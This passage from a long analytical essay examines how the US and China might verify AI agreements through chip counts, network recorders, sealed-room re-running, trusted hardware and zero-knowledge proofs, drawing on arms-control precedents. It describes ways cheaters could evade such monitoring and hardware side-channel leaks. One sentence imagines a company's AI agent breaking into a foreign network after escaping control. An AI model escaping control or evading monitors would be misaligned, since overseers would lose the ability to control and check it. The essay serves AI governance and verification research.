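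The worst case is the theft of model weights, which would spare the thief the cost of training. The run on 100,000 chips described earlier would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a Chinese company, freeing up the chips would matter more than saving the money, because 100,000 chips are nearly a tenth of China's total in the count. The company could use them for something else, such as improving the stolen model.

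Methods could be as valuable as weights and would be easier to carry out of the building. The United States, as the leader, would learn less in return, because its researchers would already have tried most of what its inspectors saw in a Chinese laboratory. The inspectors would presumably find some surprises, because Chinese engineers have had to do more with fewer chips. American intelligence analysts expected much the same imbalance in 1951, when they warned that Moscow would gain heavily from inspecting atomic research.

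The danger that inspection would add depends on how well companies already protect their models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. At that level a company can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees, but not the intelligence service of a major state. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its protection of model weights, but did not claim to be safe from the most capable state attackers. Inspectors would not make things much worse if Chinese spies can already steal the weights over a network, but a visitor inside the building would become more useful to spies if the networks became secure.

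Competitors can also copy a good deal without stealing a model's weights. They can send the model large numbers of questions and train their own model on its answers, which engineers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation gives an imperfect copy, so the weights and training methods would still be worth having.

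An American government could offer to exchange visits only to data centres, much as Eisenhower left weapons design out of his proposal. China would then have most of Moscow's reasons to refuse, except the fear that inspection would endanger its deterrent.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

The best evidence of how China might react comes from an argument about checks on individual chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to catch smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location.

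One method uses the speed of signals to limit where a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is not in China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem closer.

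On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below American performance limits, and the US government had just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking features and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to submit an explanation with supporting documents.

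Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that such features would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials published no proof to the contrary, but in the following weeks they discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports. Nvidia later built location software, Reuters reported in December 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it.

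The Chinese reaction resembles the Soviet one in some ways. In both cases, the government that was behind treated a check by its rival as a means of spying, and perhaps of control. A location check of the kind described above would reveal only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server. Repeated checks could reveal more, such as how many chips were working at a site and when. But the regulator's complaint about remote shutdown had nothing to do with secrets, and was closer to the Soviet dislike of "foreign patronage" than to the fear of aerial photography.

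The dispute is weak evidence about an inspection agreement, though. China would have got nothing in return for the location checks, and the United States designed them to enforce controls that China regards as hostile. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helps with that. A country also doesn't have to be behind to suspect its rival's hardware. The United States shut Huawei out of its telephone networks when Huawei was a world leader in that equipment.

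### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which seems to contradict the idea that the state behind in AI would be secretive. Anyone can already download and run these models, so inspection could not be used to steal them.

DeepSeek has also published figures that an inspector would ask for. In its report on the V3 model, from December 2024, it said that it had used 2,048 H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. This works out at about 57 days. The company also gave the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and said that the model used 37 billion of its weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

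6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as an H100, so the chips could have done 10²⁵ in that time. Utilization was therefore about 33 per cent, or lower if one counts the faster, less precise arithmetic that DeepSeek used for part of the work. Anyone could work out the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization without an inspection.

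This openness is real, but the company decides how far it goes. DeepSeek said that its figures left out earlier research and experiments. Some Americans suspected that it had far more chips than it admitted, and outsiders had no way to settle the question, whereas an inspector would have asked to see any other chips. Published weights also don't reveal who else uses a data centre or where its hardware came from, which is what China would most want to hide.

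Companies that are behind have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Free models attract users and programmers who would otherwise choose an American product, and the company gives up less by releasing a model when a better one is already on sale. These companies may stop publishing if the gap closes. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025. American companies publish weights too, but gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was well short of the company's best model.

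How close a company is to the frontier seems to influence which secrets it keeps. Chinese companies publish models somewhat behind the frontier, while American companies guard the ones on it. But the Chinese government is more protective of know-how than these publications suggest. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

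### American fears of Chinese spies

Many American officials would assume that some Chinese members of an inspection team were intelligence officers, and they could point to court cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Keeping inspectors out of the laboratories would not remove the fear, because the material he stole was about data centres.

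Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned that November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The New York Times had reported that he had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The spying accusations are unproven. China's foreign ministry called them "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets or national security had suffered, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the accusations did not come up when Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that month.

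The affair did not stop the two governments from talking about AI, but talking exposes very little. A proposal to let Chinese engineers into OpenAI or Google would be much easier to attack. Senator Knowland imagined Soviet aircraft dropping bombs during peaceful reconnaissance, while a senator today could point to an actual conviction. Congress would probably resist, though it has never had such a plan to vote on.

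### Who wants to be warned?

Daley, who proposes an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, argues that the state behind might want such monitoring more than the state ahead. A country that is behind may welcome the warning, but a leader that expects its lead to become permanent would not, because the warning would give its rival time to react.

Suppose the state ahead in AI needs four months to train a model, and its rival needs six months to match it after learning about it. If the rival learns about the model only when it is finished, the leading state has six months alone with it. If the leading state has to declare the training run at the start, the rival begins four months earlier and the lead shrinks to two months. The leading state also receives the rival's declarations, but most of them will concern models no better than those it already has.

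Whether this matters depends on what a few months are worth. If the leader would only lose some sales, it might accept that to be sure its rival is not preparing a surprise. If six months would be enough to make the lead permanent and two months would not, one honest declaration could lose the leader everything it hoped to gain. Daley therefore thinks the agreement is most plausible when neither side can count on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. Each would also have to think that scrambling to respond to a surprise would hurt it more than secrecy would help it.

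The example assumes that the rival can use the warning. A country with an eighteenth of the world's leading chips may have no spare cluster on which to start a competing training run, and it would not learn how to build the model just from knowing that a run has begun. A shortage of chips makes a warning less useful to China and less harmful for the United States to give. But a country that can't compete might respond with sabotage instead. Daley says that disclosure can be reassuring or destabilizing, depending on how decisive states expect the race to be.

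Trump has talked as if winning in AI would be decisive. "But whoever wins SI wins", he said in November, according to Frudd. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) If he means this and believes the United States is far ahead, then on Daley's argument he has little reason to accept monitoring. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI. Daley and Chan can both be right, because a duty to declare training runs might reduce the lead, while talks would not. Chan still thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

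A government that expects to catch up in AI may also expect to overtake its rival, and it would then be the one giving the warnings. McGuire thinks China's belief that it can catch up makes cooperation harder.

In 1955 the United States was ahead and wanted inspection to warn it of a surprise attack, but the Soviet Union would have revealed targets by agreeing. In AI, the state ahead has more to lose from declaring a training run, because the disclosure would help its rivals catch up sooner.

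### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The quoted passages refer to exchanging views on "risks and benefits" but don't mention inspection or verification.

The talks are part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, and the next was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help prepare for verification, since inspectors would need tests that both countries accepted. But each country would be testing its own models.

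The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not conduct major military actions without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

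The presidents' promise would be hard to monitor. A human officer who approves every target in a second would look the same from outside as one who studies each case, and an inspector would have to examine the military software itself to tell them apart. That difficulty may be one reason the presidents could agree so easily, since neither side expects to check the promise.

Neither government seems to have published a position on inspecting data centres or laboratories. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would probably include an international inspectorate, but he has also said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. China has accepted international inspectors at its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but it does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal. It says that asking it to join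 nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia is unreasonable while its own arsenal is so much smaller. China's position on nuclear weapons is closer to the Soviet attitude of 1955 than anything it has said about AI.

Whether China would risk exposing its weaknesses also depends on what it thinks the United States would do with the information. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that his government was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. A few days before that, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026). A Chinese official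 deciding whether to let Americans count the country's chips would probably give more weight to the controls than to Colby's assurance.

Secrecy could be a problem even for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information. If a company's AI agent broke into a network in the other country, an American company might have to explain which model it was and how it had escaped control, while a Chinese company might have to explain where it got the chips.

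## Can inspection show compliance and little else?

States have at least twice agreed on inspection equipment that checked a narrow fact about weapons without revealing most of the surrounding secrets. Inspectors could do something similar for AI now if they only wanted to count chips. It is much harder to show what the chips have computed without revealing the owner's code or model weights, and the equipment for this exists mostly as designs and prototypes.

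### The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989. On 24 March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, governments from NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each member could fly over any part of the others' territory, up to a yearly quota. A government could keep flights away from a place to protect aircraft from danger, but not to protect secrets.

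The 1992 Open Skies Treaty limited the equipment. Ordinary cameras could have a ground resolution no sharper than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to show how either works. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and 3 metres for radar. The host country's staff could examine the aircraft and its cameras before take-off, and they flew with the visitors. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft. Both governments kept a copy of the pictures, and any other member could buy one, so the host knew what the visitors had recorded.

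These rules had less to protect than they would have had in 1955. By 1992 American and Russian satellites were taking sharper pictures than the treaty allowed, so the flights revealed little that the other side could not already see.

The treaty's members flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States left on 22 November 2020. Washington complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, added that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to plan strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Khrushchev had made the same complaint about the American proposal in 1955. Russia left in December 2021, after the remaining members declined to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington. The others kept the treaty in force, but its flights no longer cover the United States and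 Russia, the two countries it mattered most to.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled both, and their first stages looked much alike. Missiles left the plant by rail in closed canisters. Inspectors could not tell from the canister alone which missile was inside, but if they could examine the missile freely, they would learn how the Soviet Union built its newest intercontinental missile.

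American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and, from 1990, used an X-ray machine called CargoScan at the exit. It scanned only enough of the missile inside its canister to measure the second stage and show that it was not an SS-20's. At missile bases, inspectors could use a neutron detector to distinguish an SS-20, which carried three warheads, from an SS-25, which carried one. Neither instrument showed how the engine or the warhead worked.

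The two sides still quarrelled over the inspection machine at Votkinsk. In March 1990 the plant sent out several missiles before they had agreed on how to operate it, and the Americans protested. The two sides settled the matter within weeks, and the INF inspections at the plant continued until 2001.

CargoScan worked because inspectors could judge compliance from the size of a rocket stage. Nuclear weapons inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody can yet measure in the same way whether an AI system will do harm. That is a serious problem for an agreement about what models can do. An agreement about training is closer to the missile case, because training requires physical equipment such as chips and cables.

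The AI proposal that most resembles CargoScan, by Scher and Thiergart, would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing the code. A group of 128 H100s could do only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology, but it works only for machines that the owner is willing not to use for large-scale training.

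Measuring some objects always risks revealing secrets. To confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine, an inspector needs evidence that depends on its design, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still describes protecting the design as a long-standing challenge. Checking what a model's owner has computed poses the same kind of problem.

### Managed access and neutral inspectors

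Managed access means inspection under agreed limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a government to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive site, and to let them choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. The government may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains the chemicals the convention covers. An instrument set up this way can identify a nerve agent without revealing the recipe for a new drug.

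In a data centre, inspectors could open racks at random, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. They would learn the number of chips and the rough layout, but would not see screens, code or customers' names. The owner could cover the serial numbers and let inspectors attach their own tags, which would protect the suppliers but prevent anyone from comparing the chips with factory records. Both sides would have to trust the cameras and tags, but not each other's computers. Inspectors could begin such visits now, but these visits cannot show what the chips are doing.

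Better records would help a little. Scher notes that states already declare relevant activities to the chemical weapons inspectorate and open their records during inspections. He suggests that AI laboratories could keep a signed ledger of their software code for later audit. The code would stay with the laboratory until an audit, but its secrecy would then depend on how the audit was done.

If a neutral body carried out inspections, its staff, rather than a rival's inspectors, would see a country's secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about 100 inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Rivals have rarely used such bodies in agreements with each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms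 in two-party arms agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. In agreements with more parties, the share was 53 per cent.

That pattern may just mean that rivals trust their own people most. Neutral inspectors also have home countries, and the CIA's use of the United Nations teams in Iraq gave governments a reason to doubt them. An AI inspector could take a job with a competitor the following year. No neutral AI inspectorate exists, but a new one could start by counting chips, the work from which its staff would learn the least.

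### Recorders on the network

To find out what the chips computed, inspectors need a record that they can't read and the owner can't alter. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes making one by tapping the cables between servers. A tap on an optical cable diverts some of the light, which carries a copy of the traffic to a sealed recorder.

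The owner keeps the recording, because it contains customers' data and business secrets. The inspectors receive only a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from the recording. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the recording, so the inspectors can't read it. Changing a single digit of the recording would change the hash completely, so if the owner later produces a false record, its hash won't match the one the inspectors hold.

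Several simple devices from different suppliers would calculate each hash, and the two sides would compare the results, so neither would have to trust a chip the other had made. The owner would also get a copy of everything the recorder sent out, so that the inspectors could not use the recorder to smuggle data.

Cankaya wants a system that governments could build from parts already on sale and install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. His paper is a working draft, published to attract corrections, and he expects people to attack the system on paper before they attack it in a laboratory. Someone still has to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared, and Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an unsolved problem. The simpler recorders that I/O fingerprinting would use at a data centre's outer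 link have the same limit, because they supply raw evidence of computing that must be checked separately.

### Re-running the work

Inspectors usually check a recording by having some of the work repeated. They pick pieces of it at random, the owner supplies the code, data and saved weights for those pieces, and a computer reruns them and compares the results. Since this requires the material the owner most wants to protect, it has to take place somewhere both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange.

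Cankaya proposes a sealed room with no outside connection, where each side brings its own computers. Both sets repeat the work, and only a short result leaves the room, in a format agreed beforehand. The machines' memory is then wiped. The inspecting side relies on its own computer for accuracy, while the inspected side relies on the walls, guards and gatekeeping devices to keep all other information in.

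Re-running the declared work would also make power readings more useful, since inspectors could measure how much electricity that work uses instead of estimating it. They still could not know how much energy hidden work uses, because the cheater chooses its number format and data, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* explains.

### One training run, from declaration to result

The company with 100,000 chips from the earlier example declared a 90-day run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. That leaves 153.5 million of its 216 million chip-hours unaccounted for, and the inspectors want to know whether those went into a second, forbidden run.

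Before training starts, the company gives the inspectors the planned dates, the number of chips, and hashes of its code and data. The inspectors count the chips and install recorders and cameras.

During the 90 days, the recorders copy the traffic, and the company stores the recordings along with regular copies of the partly trained model. The inspectors receive a steady stream of hashes. The company also uses hashes to commit to a log of what each part of the cluster was doing, without revealing the log.

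The inspectors then divide the record into about 1.3 million pieces, each covering the work of 1,000 chips for ten minutes. They choose some at random, and the company only then learns which. The company takes the recordings, code and weights for those pieces into the sealed room, where the computers check them against the hashes and repeat the work. The inspectors learn only whether the company declared each piece correctly.

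They would need surprisingly few pieces, because a large forbidden run takes up a large part of the cluster. The chance of missing it is the chance that every piece they draw comes from somewhere else:

| Hidden training run | Share of the cluster's chip-hours | Pieces to check for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | 931 |

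A sealed room with 1,000 chips could repeat 931 pieces in less than a week. The inspectors would leave with a chip count, some dates and 931 yes-or-no answers. The answers would take up 117 bytes.

The calculation assumes that the recording is complete and that re-running always exposes a false entry, but either assumption may be wrong. Two chips can round the same numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a cheater might hide something in them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post on whether inspectors could stop training while companies go on running finished models, says inspectors would have to meet at least one of three standards: account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or use re-running to shrink any hidden channel below 0.01 per cent of its capacity. The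 post reports no known prototype that met any of these.

Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms. If one piece in 10,000 failed because of a faulty chip, 931 checks would produce a false alarm about 9 per cent of the time, and 50 clusters would produce four or five every quarter. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or cheating. Each disclosure would reveal more than the original check, and a rival could ask for them just to learn more.

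Some of the work might never be brought into the room for inspection. If an intelligence agency had used a tenth of the cluster, about one in ten of the samples inspectors drew would come from its work, and the agency would be very unlikely to hand over its code.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also record its own use. Some chips already have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip holds a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a statement of which program it ran. An inspector can check the signature and read the statement without seeing the program itself.

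Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the statements. China's regulator objected to Nvidia's H20 over alleged back doors, so it probably wouldn't accept Nvidia's word for what Chinese chips were doing, and Washington probably wouldn't accept Huawei's. The technology also isn't ready for large runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that it needs more research, and that Nvidia's H100 version is suited only to limited tasks on one chip until it works across a whole cluster.

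Chips already report less sensitive readings, such as how hard they are working and how much power they draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used only these readings, without weights or data, to tell training from other work. They tested their detector on nine chip models against 20 families of tricks for disguising training, over five rounds in which the detector and the disguises each improved. The final detector was right 98.2 per cent of the time, which is good for a first screening, but at that error rate it would misjudge 18 out of every 1,000 readings. Inspectors would also need to know that the owner had not tampered with the software that reports the readings.

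*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI model that runs inside a secure area, reads an organization's private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. In one version, the AI sends some of the material to an outside company's model for harder reasoning. No government would allow that if the company were from a rival country. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, says it has built the first system for testing a company's private frontier model on a private set of questions without either side seeing the other's material. Both methods could help governments check a model's abilities without copying it.

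True-or-false answers can reveal a lot, since twenty of them are enough to pick out one possibility among a million. An inspector free to choose the questions might learn which of many training methods a company used without seeing any code. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets you prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. She holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she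 is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

An AI company could use the same principle with much harder mathematics. It would first give the inspectors a hash of its data and starting weights, then prove that it had carried out each training step correctly from that data and those weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), software can combine the proofs for each step into a single certificate for the whole run. Another kind of proof takes less computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of the training, but it shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose.

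The inspectors would receive the statement and the proof, while the code, data and weights could stay hidden. They would not have to trust the company's chips, because a faulty or dishonest chip could not produce a valid proof. This is the best protection any of the proposals offers, but it is the furthest from use on a large training run. In 2026 one of the fastest systems could prove the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at about 174 tokens a minute. At that rate, going once through the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3 would take about 160,000 years. More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the work, and training a modern model takes far more arithmetic per token than running GPT-2.

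Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the time to prove a model's answer from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that when a model consults an outside source of information, mathematicians have found limits on how efficiently anyone can check its work, even if nothing has to be kept secret.

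Even a faster proof would show only that a declared run took place as described. To judge whether the company had obeyed the agreement, inspectors would still need the chip count and some account of how the same chips were used for the rest of the month. Cankaya treats these proofs as a replacement for the sealed room if they mature.

### Equipment built by a rival

All the methods that use recorders or sensors require a government to let its rival's equipment into its most important data centres, and that equipment might be used to spy. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers hardware that is hidden inside a server too well for a trained inspector to find and that sends out data by any available physical route, such as radio or sound.

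MIRI proposes to tolerate small leaks, because stopping every one would cost far more. This would still protect well against the theft of a model, since a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit a second. It would protect methods much less. A paragraph explaining how a company made its training more efficient is about 8,000 bits long and would leak in eight seconds. A hidden device would first have to find the paragraph, which is harder than copying everything, but a state that already had a spy inside could tell the device where to look.

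Cankaya also relies on deterrence. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once, whereas an open enemy can keep attacking. His argument applies to spying through the equipment as well as to cheating, but only if discovery has consequences for the spy. Governments that catch each other's spies usually expel a few people and carry on, and a state that valued the agreement might do the same. The attacker can also practise in secret on a copy of the system until the attack works.

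### Buildings that nobody declared

Recorders cannot monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about. The fingerprinting proposal does not cover undeclared computing, and re-running can only sample recorded work. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, but that would miss chips made or smuggled before the tracking began.

Inspectors will therefore sometimes have to visit a site in person. *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines challenge inspections with protection for whistleblowers who report concealed chips or undeclared data centres. A tip would narrow the search to one building, which is much better than a right to look anywhere. But the state being searched might suspect that the tip came from a spy or that its rival had made it up to get into a military base.

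Managed access could keep such a search narrow if the chip threshold were high, because inspectors could check the power supply and cooling first and leave if they found nothing unusual. Under a 16-chip limit, they would have to look inside cupboards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member has requested one. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation they can't prove, or to invite one in return.

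### More from the same pictures

Inspection equipment designed to show little beyond compliance can come to reveal more, even if no one changes it. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman argued that new technology helps both inspectors and spies, because better sensors and analysis reveal more about everything, including what the agreement doesn't cover. A state that opens itself to inspection needs to know what the other side has collected. According to Daley, Vaynman calls this "demonstrable control over collected information".

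In 2016 Vincent Stewart, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that new digital cameras and image processing gave Russia valuable intelligence on American bases, ports and infrastructure from its flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. The treaty still limited the pictures to a resolution of 30 centimetres. Its supporters answered that commercial satellites were selling pictures about as sharp, so the flights probably revealed little more. But the limit that negotiators chose in 1992 did not fix how much an analyst could learn from a picture in 2016, and AI will probably let analysts learn still more.

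Daley turns Vaynman's concern into a design requirement, which he calls filterability. The compliance finding must be separable from the other secrets, and the inspected side must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they don't need. The 1992 rules partly met this requirement because the host had a copy of every picture, but the host could not check what analysts did with their copies.

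Daley wants experts to state what each method could reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He gives no figures from them and warns that they do not show whether filterability is possible across a whole agreement with a hostile state. Rules about the inspectors' data also cannot control what intelligence services learn elsewhere.

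### Daley's feedback loop

Suppose a company worries that its monthly reports reveal when its new models will be released, and its government persuades a rival country to accept yearly reports instead. Inspectors can then no longer tell a steady computing load from a two-month burst of training. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's legislature point this out and demand cameras and interviews. The company's government refuses because these would reveal more than the monthly reports did, and the refusal makes the opponents more suspicious.

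In Daley's feedback loop, fear of espionage restricts access, less access leaves more doubt, and the people who must approve the agreement cite that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis can make this worse because, while it helps inspectors find violations in the data they have, it also makes the inspected state more afraid of handing the data over.

Someone who wants no agreement can make use of a real doubt about verification. Daley gives an example from Nancy Gallagher's history, in which a nuclear test could be muffled by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed the best conditions for a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. The same could happen with AI, because someone can always think of another way to hide a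 training run by splitting it up.

The loop can be avoided. In the 1980s, American negotiators narrowed their demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" once they had to accept the same access themselves. Reciprocity restrains demands best when both sides have similar things to hide. That is doubtful in AI, where China has more to fear from inspection of its data centres and the United States from inspection of its laboratories.

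Daley doesn't think anyone can break the loop, so he offers his remedies as ways to slow it. Experts would test claims about cheating under conditions both sides had agreed to in advance, disclose who paid for the work, let others repeat it, and publish how uncertain the results were. A panel with security clearances, trusted by both sides, would handle tests that might teach someone to cheat. Anyone who demanded more access would need evidence that the existing checks had failed, not just a description of how they might.

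Daley also wants this work to begin before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the test ban treaty of 1996 used many of them. AI changes too fast for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with each country on its own. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly recommended setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later wanted to.

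Finally, Daley insists on speed, because finding a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model gives no warning. In the worked example, the inspectors drew their sample after 90 days. A company that used the whole cluster for a secret run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP on the 29th day, two months before anyone checked. If the inspectors drew even one piece each day and re-ran it immediately, they could catch that company on the first day.
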